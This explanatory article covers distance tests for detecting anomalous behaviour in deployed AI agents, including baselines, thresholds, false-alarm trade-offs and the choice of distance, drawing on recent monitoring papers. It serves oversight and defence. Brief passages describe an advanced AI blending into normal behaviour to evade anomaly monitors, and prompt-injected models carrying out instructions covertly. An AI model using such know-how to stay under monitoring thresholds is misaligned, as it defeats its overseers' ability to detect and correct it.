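# Distance tests for detecting anomalous behaviour in AI systems, and how the choice of distance affects false alarms

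## What a distance test on behaviour is

A distance test on behaviour is a method for noticing when a deployed AI system has begun to act unusually. The operator records what the system does in each run, which is one completed piece of work, such as a conversation or a task. A program turns the record into a list of numbers, called the behaviour vector, and measures how far that vector lies from a baseline. The baseline is a set of runs that the operator accepts as normal, together with statistics that summarise them, such as their average. If the distance exceeds a fixed threshold, the program raises an alarm and somebody looks at the run.

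Much of the difficulty is in choosing how to measure distance. Statisticians have many formulas for the distance between two lists of numbers, and a run can be close to the baseline under one formula and far from it under another. The choice affects how often the monitor raises false alarms and how many real anomalies it misses.

### A customer-service agent as the example

A language model might handle customer service for an online shop, talking with customers and calling tools, which are small programs that look up an order, change an address or process an exchange. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used simulation of this job. A language model plays the customer, and the agent being tested has a set of tools and a list of policy rules. The benchmark decides whether the agent succeeded by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. According to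 *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, the retail half of *τ-bench* has 15 tools, seven of which change records, and 115 tasks such as cancellations, returns and exchanges.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a monitor for agents on this benchmark. Failures there are easy to overlook because the agent tends to stay fluent to the end. In one retail run, the agent called the exchange tool with the order number #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up. The call read like any other exchange request, but the shop's system could not find the order, and the agent gave up shortly afterwards.

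How does a run like that become a vector? One simple way, which *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes among its detectors, is to count how often the agent calls each tool. Another detector in the same paper uses ten general features, such as the length of the run, the variety of tools and the share of calls that change something. Invented numbers for five tools make the arithmetic visible:

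| Calls to | Average in normal runs | Standard deviation | An ordinary exchange | A run that skips the look-ups and gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer look-up | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Order look-up | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Product look-up | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Exchange | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Transfer to a human | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The standardised Euclidean distance, one of several candidates, is calculated by dividing the gap between the run and the average for each tool by the standard deviation, squaring the five results, adding them and taking the square root. The ordinary exchange has a distance of 0.9. The other run has a distance of 5.1, mostly because it lacks the customer look-up that nearly every normal run contains and ends in a transfer that few of them contain. A threshold of 3 would flag only the second run.

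Naagarajan and Streif apply nearly the same arithmetic to a far longer vector, which holds the agent's internal activations, the numbers inside the network just before the agent acts. For their eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the vector has 4,096 numbers at every step. They measure each step's distance from the average of the normal steps, and the run's distance is the largest of these.

"Normal" here means acceptable, not necessarily common. Only 64 of the 660 runs in the main test succeeded, and the baseline comes from those 64, so the agent's typical run counts as an anomaly. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean harm, because an odd but legitimate customer request can push a good run far from the average. A bad run can also happen to resemble a good one and so have a small distance.

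### False alarms, misses and the threshold

A false alarm is an alarm on a normal run. A miss is an anomalous run that raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that raise an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of anomalous runs that do. (The share of alarms that turn out to be real is a different quantity, precision, and it depends on how rare anomalies are.)

Normal runs vary, so their distances vary too. The pattern of distances when nothing is wrong is the null distribution, and the false-alarm rate is simply the part of it that lies above the threshold. Anomalous runs have a distribution of their own, usually further out but overlapping with the first. Suppose the distances of normal runs follow a bell curve centred on 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and those of anomalous runs follow the same curve centred on 3.1. Moving the threshold then gives:

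| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2.8 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| 3.1 | 6.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3.4 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 69.1% |

Every row describes the same monitor. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.4 removes more than nine in ten of the false alarms but raises the share of missed anomalies from about one in six to more than two in three. No threshold avoids this trade-off while the two curves overlap, and only changing the vector or the distance can separate them.

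The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is a common single-number summary. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous run has a larger distance than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two bell curves above have an AUROC of about 0.86.

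On the 660 runs, Naagarajan and Streif's activation distance has an AUROC of 0.787, with a 95% interval from 0.708 to 0.857. Transcript length alone has an AUROC of 0.640, so part of what any such monitor picks up may be quite crude. For failures in which no tool returned an error, the activation distance's AUROC falls to 0.624, measured on a separate pool of 73 failures and 62 successes. That is a modest result for the failures where an operator most needs help.

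The figures for particular thresholds come from a smaller set of 165 runs and a score that adds together the activation distance, a text distance and a check for tool errors. Allowing 5%, 10% and 20% false alarms gives detection rates of 57.6%, 63.2% and 70.8%. The exact values are unreliable because the false-alarm rates are based on only 21 normal runs, and the precision figures imply that the three rates correspond to one, two and four flagged normal runs.

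The combined score has an AUROC of 0.859 on these runs, almost the same as the invented bell curves, but the bell curves would give detection rates of about 44%, 59% and 75% at the same three settings. The real score detects more when the false alarm rate is low and less when it is high. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, so two monitors with the same AUROC can perform quite differently at the threshold in use.

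### One run, a batch of runs, and repetition

The customer-service monitor described so far compares one run with the baseline. Some monitors make this comparison before the system answers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that scores a language model's internal states as the model finishes processing a prompt, and withholds the answer if their distance from the baseline is too large.

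Other changes can't be seen in any single run. Suppose the shop's agent normally grants a refund in 8% of conversations and, after a software update, grants one in 12%. Each refund looks ordinary because many normal conversations end in one. But over 500 conversations, the old rate would produce about 40 refunds, give or take 6, and the new rate produces about 60. Comparing a batch with the baseline reveals the shift because averaging cancels much of the variation between conversations. The false-alarm rate is then the share of normal batches that raise an alarm, and the operator can't tell from a batch alarm which run to open.

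Either comparison can also run repeatedly, on every conversation or every night's batch, and each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. A nightly test with a 1% false-alarm rate has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in thirty nights, if the nights are independent. When a monitor scores each step of a single run, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) addresses this directly with a monitor that combines a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its words and data on its actions at each step. The monitor keeps a running total of small departures from what it predicts based on healthy runs. Dubey sets the threshold using the highest total each healthy run reaches, so the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs, however many steps they contain. Naagarajan and Streif's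 rule of taking the most unusual step also gives a false-alarm rate for whole runs, as long as the threshold comes from complete runs.

### Where the method comes from

Each of these forms has an older counterpart. In 1936 the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published a distance between a point and a whole distribution that accounts for the spread of each measurement and the correlations between them. Harold Hotelling's T-squared statistic, from 1931, does the same for the average of a batch. Control charts, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, test repeated samples from a production line and signal when the process leaves its usual limits.

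A distance test is attractive for monitoring AI agents because it needs no labelled examples of failure. A trained classifier does need them, and Naagarajan and Streif note that a newly deployed monitor usually has none. They also trained a classifier on the activations of their 165 runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.793, below the 0.842 of the plain distance. But 21 successes are very few to train a classifier on, so a larger labelled set could reverse this result. A distance test also still requires somebody to establish which runs were good enough for the baseline.

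Another argument for distance tests is that they may catch failures nobody has seen yet. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists about detecting AI systems that slip out of human control. One of them, an AI safety researcher, considered anomaly detection the best available approach to unfamiliar threats, but added that a sufficiently advanced system could blend into normal behaviour. Other interviewees described a mixed record for anomaly detection in cybersecurity, where hand-written signatures of known attacks have historically worked better than automatic anomaly flags. Specific checks for known failures are therefore worth keeping alongside a distance test.

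### Two ways the distance affects false alarms

What a badly chosen distance does to a monitor depends on where the threshold comes from.

Some operators calculate the threshold from a formula. If normal vectors follow a multivariate bell curve whose average and correlations are known, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows the chi-squared distribution. For ten features, it should exceed 18.3 in 5% of normal runs. The same threshold can produce more false alarms with the standardised Euclidean distance, which ignores correlations. If the ten features always rise and fall together, as counts of various actions might roughly do when conversations vary in length, this squared distance is ten times the square of a single standardised number. It exceeds 18.3 whenever that number is more than 1.35 standard deviations from its average. This happens in about 18% of normal runs, more than three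 times the rate the operator expected.

The Mahalanobis distance can also give misleading results, because it is sensitive to errors in the estimated correlations and to data that do not form a roughly elliptical cloud. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for agents trained by trial and error, lists this sensitivity as the distance's main limitation.

Alternatively, one can set the threshold so that 5% of held-out normal runs, which were not used to build the baseline, have distances above it. Future normal runs will then raise alarms about 5% of the time under any distance, provided that they resemble the held-out ones. A poor distance no longer increases false alarms, but it makes the monitor miss more anomalies. The choice of distance also determines which anomalies it misses.

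Naagarajan and Streif's results show this on real failures, though the two scores they compare differ in the vector as well as the distance. With both false-alarm rates set at 10%, the activation distance flags 80 of 144 failures, and a cosine distance (one that compares only the directions of two vectors) on the text of the run flags 90. Both flag the same 62. The 18 that only the activation distance flags are typically well-formed tool calls with made-up details, like the placeholder order number. The 28 that only the text distance flags tend to be short conversations in which the agent hands the customer to a human straight away.

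A monitor can meet a fixed false-alarm rate without detecting anything. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which trains its monitors on runs with known outcomes, set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. On a successor to τ-bench, one monitor had a false-alarm rate of 8.8% and detected 83.7% of failures, while another had a false-alarm rate of 11.2%. Of the 48 monitors across all the benchmarks, 25 never raised an alarm.

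The requirement that new runs resemble the calibration runs is also easy to violate. Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, then used it on Llama-3.1-8B with matched tasks and tools. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of Llama's healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Using Llama's own runs to set the baseline and threshold gave an AUROC of 0.885.

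## Building the behaviour vector and the baseline

Before choosing a distance, an operator has to decide what to record about each run and which runs to accept as normal. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, describes a common pattern of converting different kinds of records into comparable features, then learning from earlier runs what counts as an anomaly. Both steps limit what any distance can detect, since a change in behaviour that doesn't change the vector cannot raise an alarm.

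### What can go into the vector

The easiest vector to build comes from the operational log, which records how many steps a run took, how many calls failed, and whether the agent handed the customer to a human. AWS's guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends tracking reasoning iterations, tool choices, escalation rates, completion rates and confidence scores, because subtle drift appears there before it appears in latency or error rates. Counts like these are easy to explain to whoever investigates an alarm, but they can be crude. For example, the ten-feature vector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* counts a call as a change to the world if the tool's name contains one of fourteen words such as "send" or "delete", so it misses changes made by tools with other names.

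Tool-call frequencies describe the mix of actions. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts 3,015 actions from 347 runs into four types: 46.6% explore, 37.5% execute, 12.6% plan and 3.3% verify. These four shares form a behaviour vector, but they omit the order of the actions, which can matter. Runs with the sequence plan, explore, plan had a success rate of 83.3%, against 92.5% overall. An operator can recover some of the order by counting pairs or triples of consecutive actions, but this makes the vector longer. Four action types give 64 possible triples, and the 15 retail tools of τ-bench give 225 possible pairs. The vector still omits the arguments of each call, so an exchange request with a made-up order number counts the same as one with a real order number.

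A text embedding does reflect wording. A separate neural network, the encoder, turns a passage into a vector of a few hundred numbers, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The embedding changes when the topic or tone changes, or when an agent apologises and gives up. It tends to change little when only a small factual detail is different, such as one wrong digit. Naagarajan and Streif embed only the first 4,000 characters of the agent's text, so two runs that differ only after that point get identical embeddings.

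Internal activations can reveal differences that do not appear in the model's text. But operators can read them only if they run the model on their own machines or the provider exposes them, and most commercial APIs do not expose them. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier detector that reads a model's attention weights, and instead uses the names and contents of tool calls, which are visible from outside.

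A behaviour vector can be built from token probabilities. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from candidates with different probabilities, and some APIs return the probabilities of the top few. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends the same short prompt each time, requests one token of output and records the logarithms of those probabilities. Fine-tuning a model, or storing its weights at lower precision, typically changes all the weights, so even one token's probabilities should change. New graphics processors or a software update may also change them and cause an alarm, even if customers would notice no difference.

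Where the API returns only text, the operator can ask a fixed set of questions at intervals and compare the answers. Three papers use this approach for slightly different purposes:

- *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) looks for changes in a model behind an API over time. It uses the same ordinary prompts for every model, so the set remains usable after a change. A rival method searches each model for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, and may have to search again whenever the model changes.
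- *KBF* (2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, to find out whether a provider has swapped one model for another. Four rewordings of its test detected every substitution tried, with no false alarms.
- *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) looks for copies of a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. It asks 25 questions three times each, embeds the answers and keeps one average vector per question. A single question picked out a copy 78.6% of the time. If the questions were independent, a majority vote over all 25 would succeed at least 98.3% of the time, but questions from the same benchmark are correlated, so the true figure may be lower.

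Because the input never changes, a shift in these answers beyond the usual random variation must come from the system, not from its customers. However, probes give no information about any particular conversation, and a system may behave well on 25 standard questions but badly on others.

### Runs that share a vector

Two runs with the same vector have the same distance from the baseline under any given formula, so some misses have nothing to do with the choice of distance.

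In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) looked for AI agents that employees run on company laptops without approval. They separate a program's behaviour (which processes it starts, how many network connections it opens and when) from its identity (the names of the software and of the services it contacts). Two programs with the same behaviour but different identities are "behavioural twins". In one pair they built, both programs run the same Python script, which keeps a command shell open and contacts a remote service every five seconds. The agent contacts Anthropic's model API, while its twin contacts a public index of Python packages. A detector that uses behaviour alone treats them alike, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on the twin.

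They then tested two behavioural rules on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were twins. The first rule flags a language interpreter, such as Python, that has a secure outgoing connection and has started a command shell. The second applies the same conditions to any program. The first rule detected nine of the 12 agents and the second detected ten, and both flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. The same argument applies to distance tests, because a distance, like these fixed rules, is a function of the behaviour vector.

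Canale and Soulis's own detector adds the identity of the remote service as a feature. It flagged none of the nine harmless workloads and detected all 12 agents in at least three of five repetitions. This perfect score is optimistic because they had corrected the detector after seeing earlier results on the same tests, all run on one laptop. The detector also has blind spots in how it uses identity, since it missed an additional agent that reached its model through an intermediary not on its list.

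They also acknowledge a limit to the twin argument. Real agents differ from ordinary automation in ways the two rules don't cover. For example, a model's reply arrives in a stream of small pieces. Exact twins may therefore be rare once the vector contains enough detail. In either case, the remedy is to add more detail to the vector.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, reports something similar for language models under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Yin's monitor compares features of the model's output with a baseline. It did worst on what Yin calls covert execution, in which the model carries out the injected instruction but leaves no trace in its output. The detection rate was 60% with every set of output features tried. The evidence is thin because the source is a single-author preprint that tested one family of models and gives no sample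 sizes for the monitoring study.

The 60% detection rate is also hard to interpret. If these runs left no trace, they would raise alarms as often as normal runs do. With most of the feature sets, the monitor's false-alarm rate was about 30%, so a detection rate of 60% implies that some trace remained. With one set, based on short strings of characters, the false-alarm rate was about twice as high, so 60% would be no better than chance. It is fair to call these runs hard to detect from outputs, but probably not invisible.

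Suppose that 40% of anomalous runs produce vectors distributed exactly like those of normal runs, and the threshold allows 5% false alarms. Even a perfect distance would then detect only 62% of anomalous runs, which is the 60% that differ plus 5% of the other 40%. A capable system might also keep its behaviour within the baseline, and Bollinger and colleagues give activity timing a low detection value because it is "easily mimicked".

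### Activations against text on the same runs

The fairest way to compare behaviour vectors is to compute several from the same runs. Naagarajan and Streif did this for the 660 customer-service runs introduced above, in which a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, plays a customer with an airline or retail request. When they score one of the 64 successful runs, they leave it out of the baseline.

They read the activations at the last token of the prompt before each action. Every step has this point, whatever the agent does next, so the steps are comparable. If *h* is the vector of activations at one step, *μ* and *σ* are the averages and standard deviations over the steps of the successful runs, and *d* is the number of activations, the distance for the step is

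z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d.

This is the standardised Euclidean distance from the earlier example, divided by the square root of the number of features. It is the root-mean-square number of standard deviations by which the step departs from the average. A typical normal step scores about 1 whether the model has 4,096 activations or 8,192, which makes scores comparable between models. A modest shift across the whole vector raises the score much more than one extreme activation does. With 4,096 activations, moving a single one from 1 to 20 standard deviations from its average raises the score only from 1 to about 1.05.

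On the smaller set of 165 runs, scoring each run by its largest step score gives an AUROC of 0.781, against 0.762 for the average over steps and 0.710 for the last step alone. On arithmetic problems, however, an average often works slightly better than the largest score.

For comparison, Naagarajan and Streif embedded the agent's text and measured its cosine distance from the average successful run. They also scored several cruder quantities on the same 660 runs:

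| What the score uses | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated calls and repeated text | 0.670 | not given | not given |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Tool sequences absent from successful runs | 0.619 | not given | not given |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

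Activations significantly outperform transcript length and text (p < 0.001 for both). Their lead over the number of steps is much smaller, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.716, and none of the three pre-specified tests covers that comparison. Adjusting for transcript length lowered the AUROC for activations to 0.679.

The scores for tool patterns are low because most failures in this data are unfinished jobs. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run against a fresh copy of the database and found that only 66 of the 596 failures contain a step after which the correct outcome became unreachable. In the rest, the agent left the job undone, and an agent that stops early rarely repeats itself. The repetition score for tool calls was above zero in only 27.2% of failures. These results are therefore evidence about detecting unfinished work, and much weaker evidence about detecting harmful actions.

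Asking another language model to judge each transcript worked worse than any of these vectors. The judge, Mistral-24B, labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its verdict probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.433. A successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one, so the transcript alone may not show whether the run succeeded.

The text embedding's result changes with the model that plays the customer. In the smaller set of 165 runs, where GPT-4o plays the customer, the text embedding has an AUROC of 0.805, slightly above the activations' 0.781. When a local Qwen model played the customer and the agent still always chose its most likely next token, the text AUROC fell to 0.547 and the activation AUROC rose to 0.810. The embedding covers only the agent's side, but the agent's words depend on what the customer wrote. The two sets contain only 21 and 13 successes, so the exact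 values are uncertain, but a fall of 0.26 is large. An operator who tests a text monitor on simulated customers should expect a different result with real ones.

Activations also outperformed text on six of seven tests with arithmetic and financial questions, where failure means a confident wrong answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on a set of school mathematics problems, 852 of 1,319 runs succeeded, and the AUROC was 0.733 for activations and 0.579 for text. The exception was Mistral-24B on the same problems, where activations scored 0.631 and text scored 0.669. Most of these differences are too small to be conclusive at these sample sizes.

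### How many runs, and how clean

Naagarajan and Streif ran their baseline experiments on the smaller set, starting from 21 successes and an AUROC of 0.842 for activations and 0.857 for text. Both AUROCs are optimistic because the 21 runs that define the baseline are also scored against it, and including a run in an average moves the average closer to that run. Leaving each run out of the baseline when scoring it gives the 0.781 and 0.805 quoted above. This also removes the plain distance's lead over the trained classifier, whose 0.793 came from runs it had not trained on. The experiments below are still useful for comparing baselines.

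Shrinking the baseline made detection only slightly worse. With random subsets of the 21 successes, the average AUROC for activations stayed between 0.81 and 0.84 with as few as five runs and was 0.803 with three. The average for text fell further, to 0.776. With Qwen on the mathematics problems, increasing the baseline from about ten successful runs to 50 raised the AUROC of either signal by less than 0.01.

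Five runs work as well as they do partly because each run contains several steps and the distance needs only an average and a standard deviation for each activation. A distance that also uses the correlations between activations has far more values to estimate. Five runs are also far too few for setting a threshold, since each run is 20% of the sample. Collecting even a few dozen successes takes many runs when the agent usually fails. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on three of 50 airline tasks, and Naagarajan and Streif estimate that it would need roughly a thousand runs to produce 64 successes.

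In practice some failures will slip into the baseline. To measure the effect, they added failed runs to the 21 successes and recalculated everything:

| Failed runs added | Share of baseline | Activations | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 19.2% | 0.848 | 0.816 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.849 | 0.753 |

The activation baseline averages over steps. Most steps in a failed run are normal because they come before the agent gives up, so nine failures barely change the baseline. The text baseline averages one vector per run, so each failed run's apologetic ending directly affects the average.

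I think operators should still be careful about contamination despite the results in the activation column, because AUROC measures only how well the distance ranks runs. If the threshold comes from the same contaminated set, the failed runs' large distances raise it. With 30% failures and a threshold set so that 10% of runs exceed it, the threshold may well fall among the failures' own distances, and the monitor will then miss many similar failures.

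The last experiment tests an out-of-date baseline. Rerunning the airline tasks with more randomness in the agent's choice of words gave 150 new runs, 41 of them successful. The AUROC was 0.818 for the original agent against its own baseline. For the changed agent, it was 0.793 against the old baseline and 0.814 after recalibration on that agent's own successes. The loss was small, but so was the change, since the model, tasks and tools stayed the same. Dubey's monitor, described earlier, fell close to chance when the model changed.

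AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data and then updating the baseline on a rolling basis: weekly for an agent under active development, monthly or less often for a stable one. A baseline frozen at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. But a rolling baseline has the opposite weakness. If the escalation rate creeps up by a tenth each month, every month looks much like the one before, and the rate has roughly tripled after a year. Keeping one old baseline for occasional comparison would catch this. (Thresholds go stale as well, which is a separate problem.)

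### Baselines for each prompt or task

A single baseline for everything an agent does mixes runs that have little in common. Suppose that normal answers to refund questions average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, and normal product comparisons average 400 words with a standard deviation of 60. Two kinds of error follow:

- If the baseline contains only refund questions, an ordinary 400-word comparison is 15 standard deviations from the average and raises a false alarm.
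- If the baseline contains both kinds in equal numbers, its average is 250 words and its standard deviation about 157. A rambling 250-word answer to a refund question, which is 7.5 standard deviations from the usual refund answer, now has a distance of zero.

With one set of statistics for all prompts, Yin's monitor had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out data, but it raised alarms on 92% of normal responses when tested on a realistic variety of inputs. When Yin compared each response only with the baseline for the same prompt, the false-alarm rate fell to 30% and the monitor still detected all the strong attacks. Replacing the features with text embeddings later raised detection of weak attacks to 75% without adding false alarms.

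The direction of this result is believable because the prompt explains much of the variation between normal responses. The sizes are less certain because the preprint reports so little. A 30% false-alarm rate is still very high. A service with 1,000 normal conversations a day would have 300 false alarms to review.

The same effect may appear in the table of 660 runs. The text embedding has an AUROC of 0.694 on airline runs and 0.612 on retail runs, but only 0.551 on the two together. Pooling probably lowers the AUROC because the two kinds of conversation typically lie at different distances from the baseline, so a normal run of one kind can be farther from it than a failure of the other. Activations have almost the same AUROC whether the airline and retail runs are separate or pooled.

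Live traffic rarely repeats a prompt word for word, so an operator usually has to settle for one baseline and one threshold per task type. Finer categories make the normal runs in each baseline more alike but leave fewer of them. They also leave requests of a new type without a baseline. Sending these requests to a person seems safer than forcing them into the nearest category.

### Checks before relying on a baseline

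- Coverage comes first, because a task type that is missing from the baseline will produce false alarms when it turns up. A type that makes up 0.5% of traffic has about an 8% chance of being absent from 500 random runs. Two to four weeks of data should also include weekends and at least one busy period.
- The evidence that a baseline run was good should come from outside the transcript, such as the final state of the order or a later complaint.
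- The number of runs should be counted per task type, and it depends on the job. Averages and standard deviations need far fewer runs than correlations or a strict threshold do. When the operator estimates how well the monitor works, no run should be compared with a baseline that includes it.
- Somebody should read a random sample. If 60 runs from the baseline all turn out to be acceptable, the share of bad ones is probably below 5%. If several are bad, the automatic definition of success needs fixing before anything else does. AWS also recommends human review for behavioural anomalies after deployment, and those reviews can show which legitimate runs the baseline lacks.
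- The baseline should record the exact versions of the model, its numerical precision, the system prompt, the tools and the text encoder. A new encoder changes every text vector even if the agent has not changed at all, and distances between old and new vectors are meaningless. Operators who keep the original transcripts can embed them again with the new encoder. For activations they need the old inputs and must run them through the new model, and if the model now behaves differently, they need new runs as well.

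## Choosing the distance for a single run

The operator needs a formula that turns each run's vector into a single number, its distance from the baseline. Euclidean, standardised Euclidean, Mahalanobis and cosine distance measure how far the run is from the baseline's average, while nearest-neighbour distance compares it with individual baseline runs. Runs whose distance is below the threshold raise no alarm. The formula determines the shape of the region these runs occupy, and therefore which anomalies the monitor misses and which harmless changes cause false alarms.

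An example with two features shows the differences. Suppose an agent's normal runs make 10 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and use 20 thousand tokens, with a standard deviation of 4. The correlation between the two features is 0.9, because longer jobs need more of both. Two new runs arrive:

- Run A makes 14 tool calls and uses 28 thousand tokens. It is a long job in the usual proportions.
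- Run B makes 12 tool calls and uses 16 thousand tokens. Each number is only one standard deviation from its average, but a run with more calls than usual almost never uses this few tokens. An agent that keeps calling a tool and getting nothing back might look like this.

### Euclidean distance

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. If xᵢ is the run's value for feature i and μᵢ is the baseline average, then

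Euclidean distance² = Σ (xᵢ − μᵢ)².

Run A is 4 calls and 8 thousand tokens above average, so its squared distance is 16 + 64 = 80. Run B's squared distance is 4 + 16 = 20, so run A looks odder. Runs within a threshold distance fall inside a circle around the average, or a sphere when there are three features.

Euclidean distance ignores how much each feature normally varies, and it depends on the units. Tokens contribute 80% of both totals because they vary more than tool calls in the chosen units. If the operator counted single tokens instead of thousands, the distances would be about 8,000 and 4,000, and tool calls would have almost no effect. A run with 30 tool calls and an average token count would then go undetected, while slightly longer replies could raise false alarms. Euclidean distance therefore suits vectors whose features share a unit and vary by similar amounts.

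### Standardised Euclidean distance

Dividing each gap by the feature's standard deviation σᵢ, as in the customer-service example, removes the units:

standardised distance² = Σ ((xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)².

Run A is two standard deviations above average on both features, so its squared distance is 4 + 4 = 8. Run B's is 1 + 1 = 2, so run A again looks odder. In the original units, the region is an ellipse whose axes run parallel to the feature axes. The run with 30 tool calls is now 10 standard deviations from average and easy to catch.

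Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gives far too much weight to features that hardly ever vary. Suppose only one of 500 baseline runs called a particular tool, and it did so once. The average number of calls per run is 0.002 and the standard deviation is about 0.045, so the next run that legitimately calls the tool once is about 22 standard deviations from average. If no baseline run called the tool, the formula would divide by zero. Operators can set a minimum standard deviation or group rare tools together.

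The same weighting can be useful. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* applies this formula, under the name "diagonal Mahalanobis distance", to the change in a model's hidden state from one layer to the next. It reports that the clearest anomalies appear in dimensions that barely vary on clean inputs. Plain Euclidean distance would give these dimensions almost no weight.

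A change in a few features can also be hard to detect when the distance includes many others, as with the one extreme activation among 4,096. Dubey's basic vector has 43 features, four of which describe how uncertain the model was about its words. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, the squared distance of a normal step averages 43 with a standard deviation of 9.3. Moving the four uncertainty features by two standard deviations each adds 16, which is only 1.7 standard deviations of the total. The squared distance over those four features alone averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the same change is 5.7 standard deviations.

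Dubey therefore keeps separate scores for text, uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm when the largest passes a threshold. That threshold has to be set using the largest of the three scores in normal data. The same applies when a monitor scores a run by its most unusual step.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance also uses the correlations between features. In matrix form,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

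where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of every feature's variance and every pair's covariance. For two features with correlation ρ and standardised gaps z₁ and z₂, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

For run A, D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2. For run B, the gaps have opposite signs, so D² is (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. Run B is now much more unusual than run A.

*Evidence-based anomaly detection in clinical domains* (2026) uses this formula as a general template. Setting Σ to the identity matrix gives Euclidean distance, setting it to the covariance matrix gives Mahalanobis distance, and keeping only the variances gives standardised Euclidean distance. The paper also proposes giving extra weight to features that help predict the quantity being checked. A monitor could weight features in a similar way, but only if the operator knows which ones matter.

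An equivalent form explains why the two runs swap places. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as

D² = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ,

where each yᵢ is the run's displacement along one of the baseline's principal directions and λᵢ is the variance of normal runs in that direction. The example has two such directions, measured here in standardised units. Normal runs have a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which calls and tokens rise together, and a variance of 0.1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Run A lies entirely along the direction with high variance, which gives 8/1.9 = 4.2. Run B lies entirely along the direction with low variance, which gives 2/0.1 = 20. A displacement of the same length adds 19 times as much to the squared distance in the low-variance direction.

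The region inside a Mahalanobis threshold is therefore a tilted ellipse, longest in the direction where normal runs vary most. *A Visualization for Comparative Analysis of Regression Models* (2026) draws the regions for two distances on the same set of points. Euclidean distance gives a circle with a radius of about 10, while Mahalanobis distance gives an elongated ellipse along the diagonal of the data.

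Run B shows why separate limits on each feature are not a substitute for a joint limit. The textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* illustrates the same problem with two negatively correlated measurements from a production process. A point can be well within the 99% limits for each measurement but outside the joint 99% ellipse.

An operator who discards low-variance directions to shorten the vector may lose much of the signal. Kamoi and Kobayashi studied an image classifier whose last layer has 512 features. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify images, but the other 503 accounted for nearly all of the Mahalanobis distance's ability to detect unfamiliar images.

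Mahalanobis distance can cause false alarms of its own, because a harmless change in the relationship between features can put a run outside the narrow side of the ellipse even if each feature looks ordinary. It also needs many runs to estimate the covariance matrix Σ, and it can't be computed if one feature is an exact combination of others. For example, the shares of exploring, executing, planning and verifying actions always add up to 100%, so Σ has no inverse until the operator drops one of the four.

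### Cosine distance

Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two vectors:

cosine distance = 1 − (x · μ) / (‖x‖ ‖μ‖).

Here x · μ is the sum of the products of matching features, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Run A is exactly 1.4 times the average vector (10, 20), so it points the same way and its distance is 0. Run B's distance is 1 − 440/(20 × 22.36) = 0.016. Run B is therefore odder than run A by cosine distance, as it is by Mahalanobis distance.

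With cosine distance, the region inside a threshold is a cone around the average direction. With two features the cone is a wedge, and a threshold of 0.0058 allows between 0.37 and 0.64 tool calls per thousand tokens. The average is 0.5, and run B is outside the range at 0.75.

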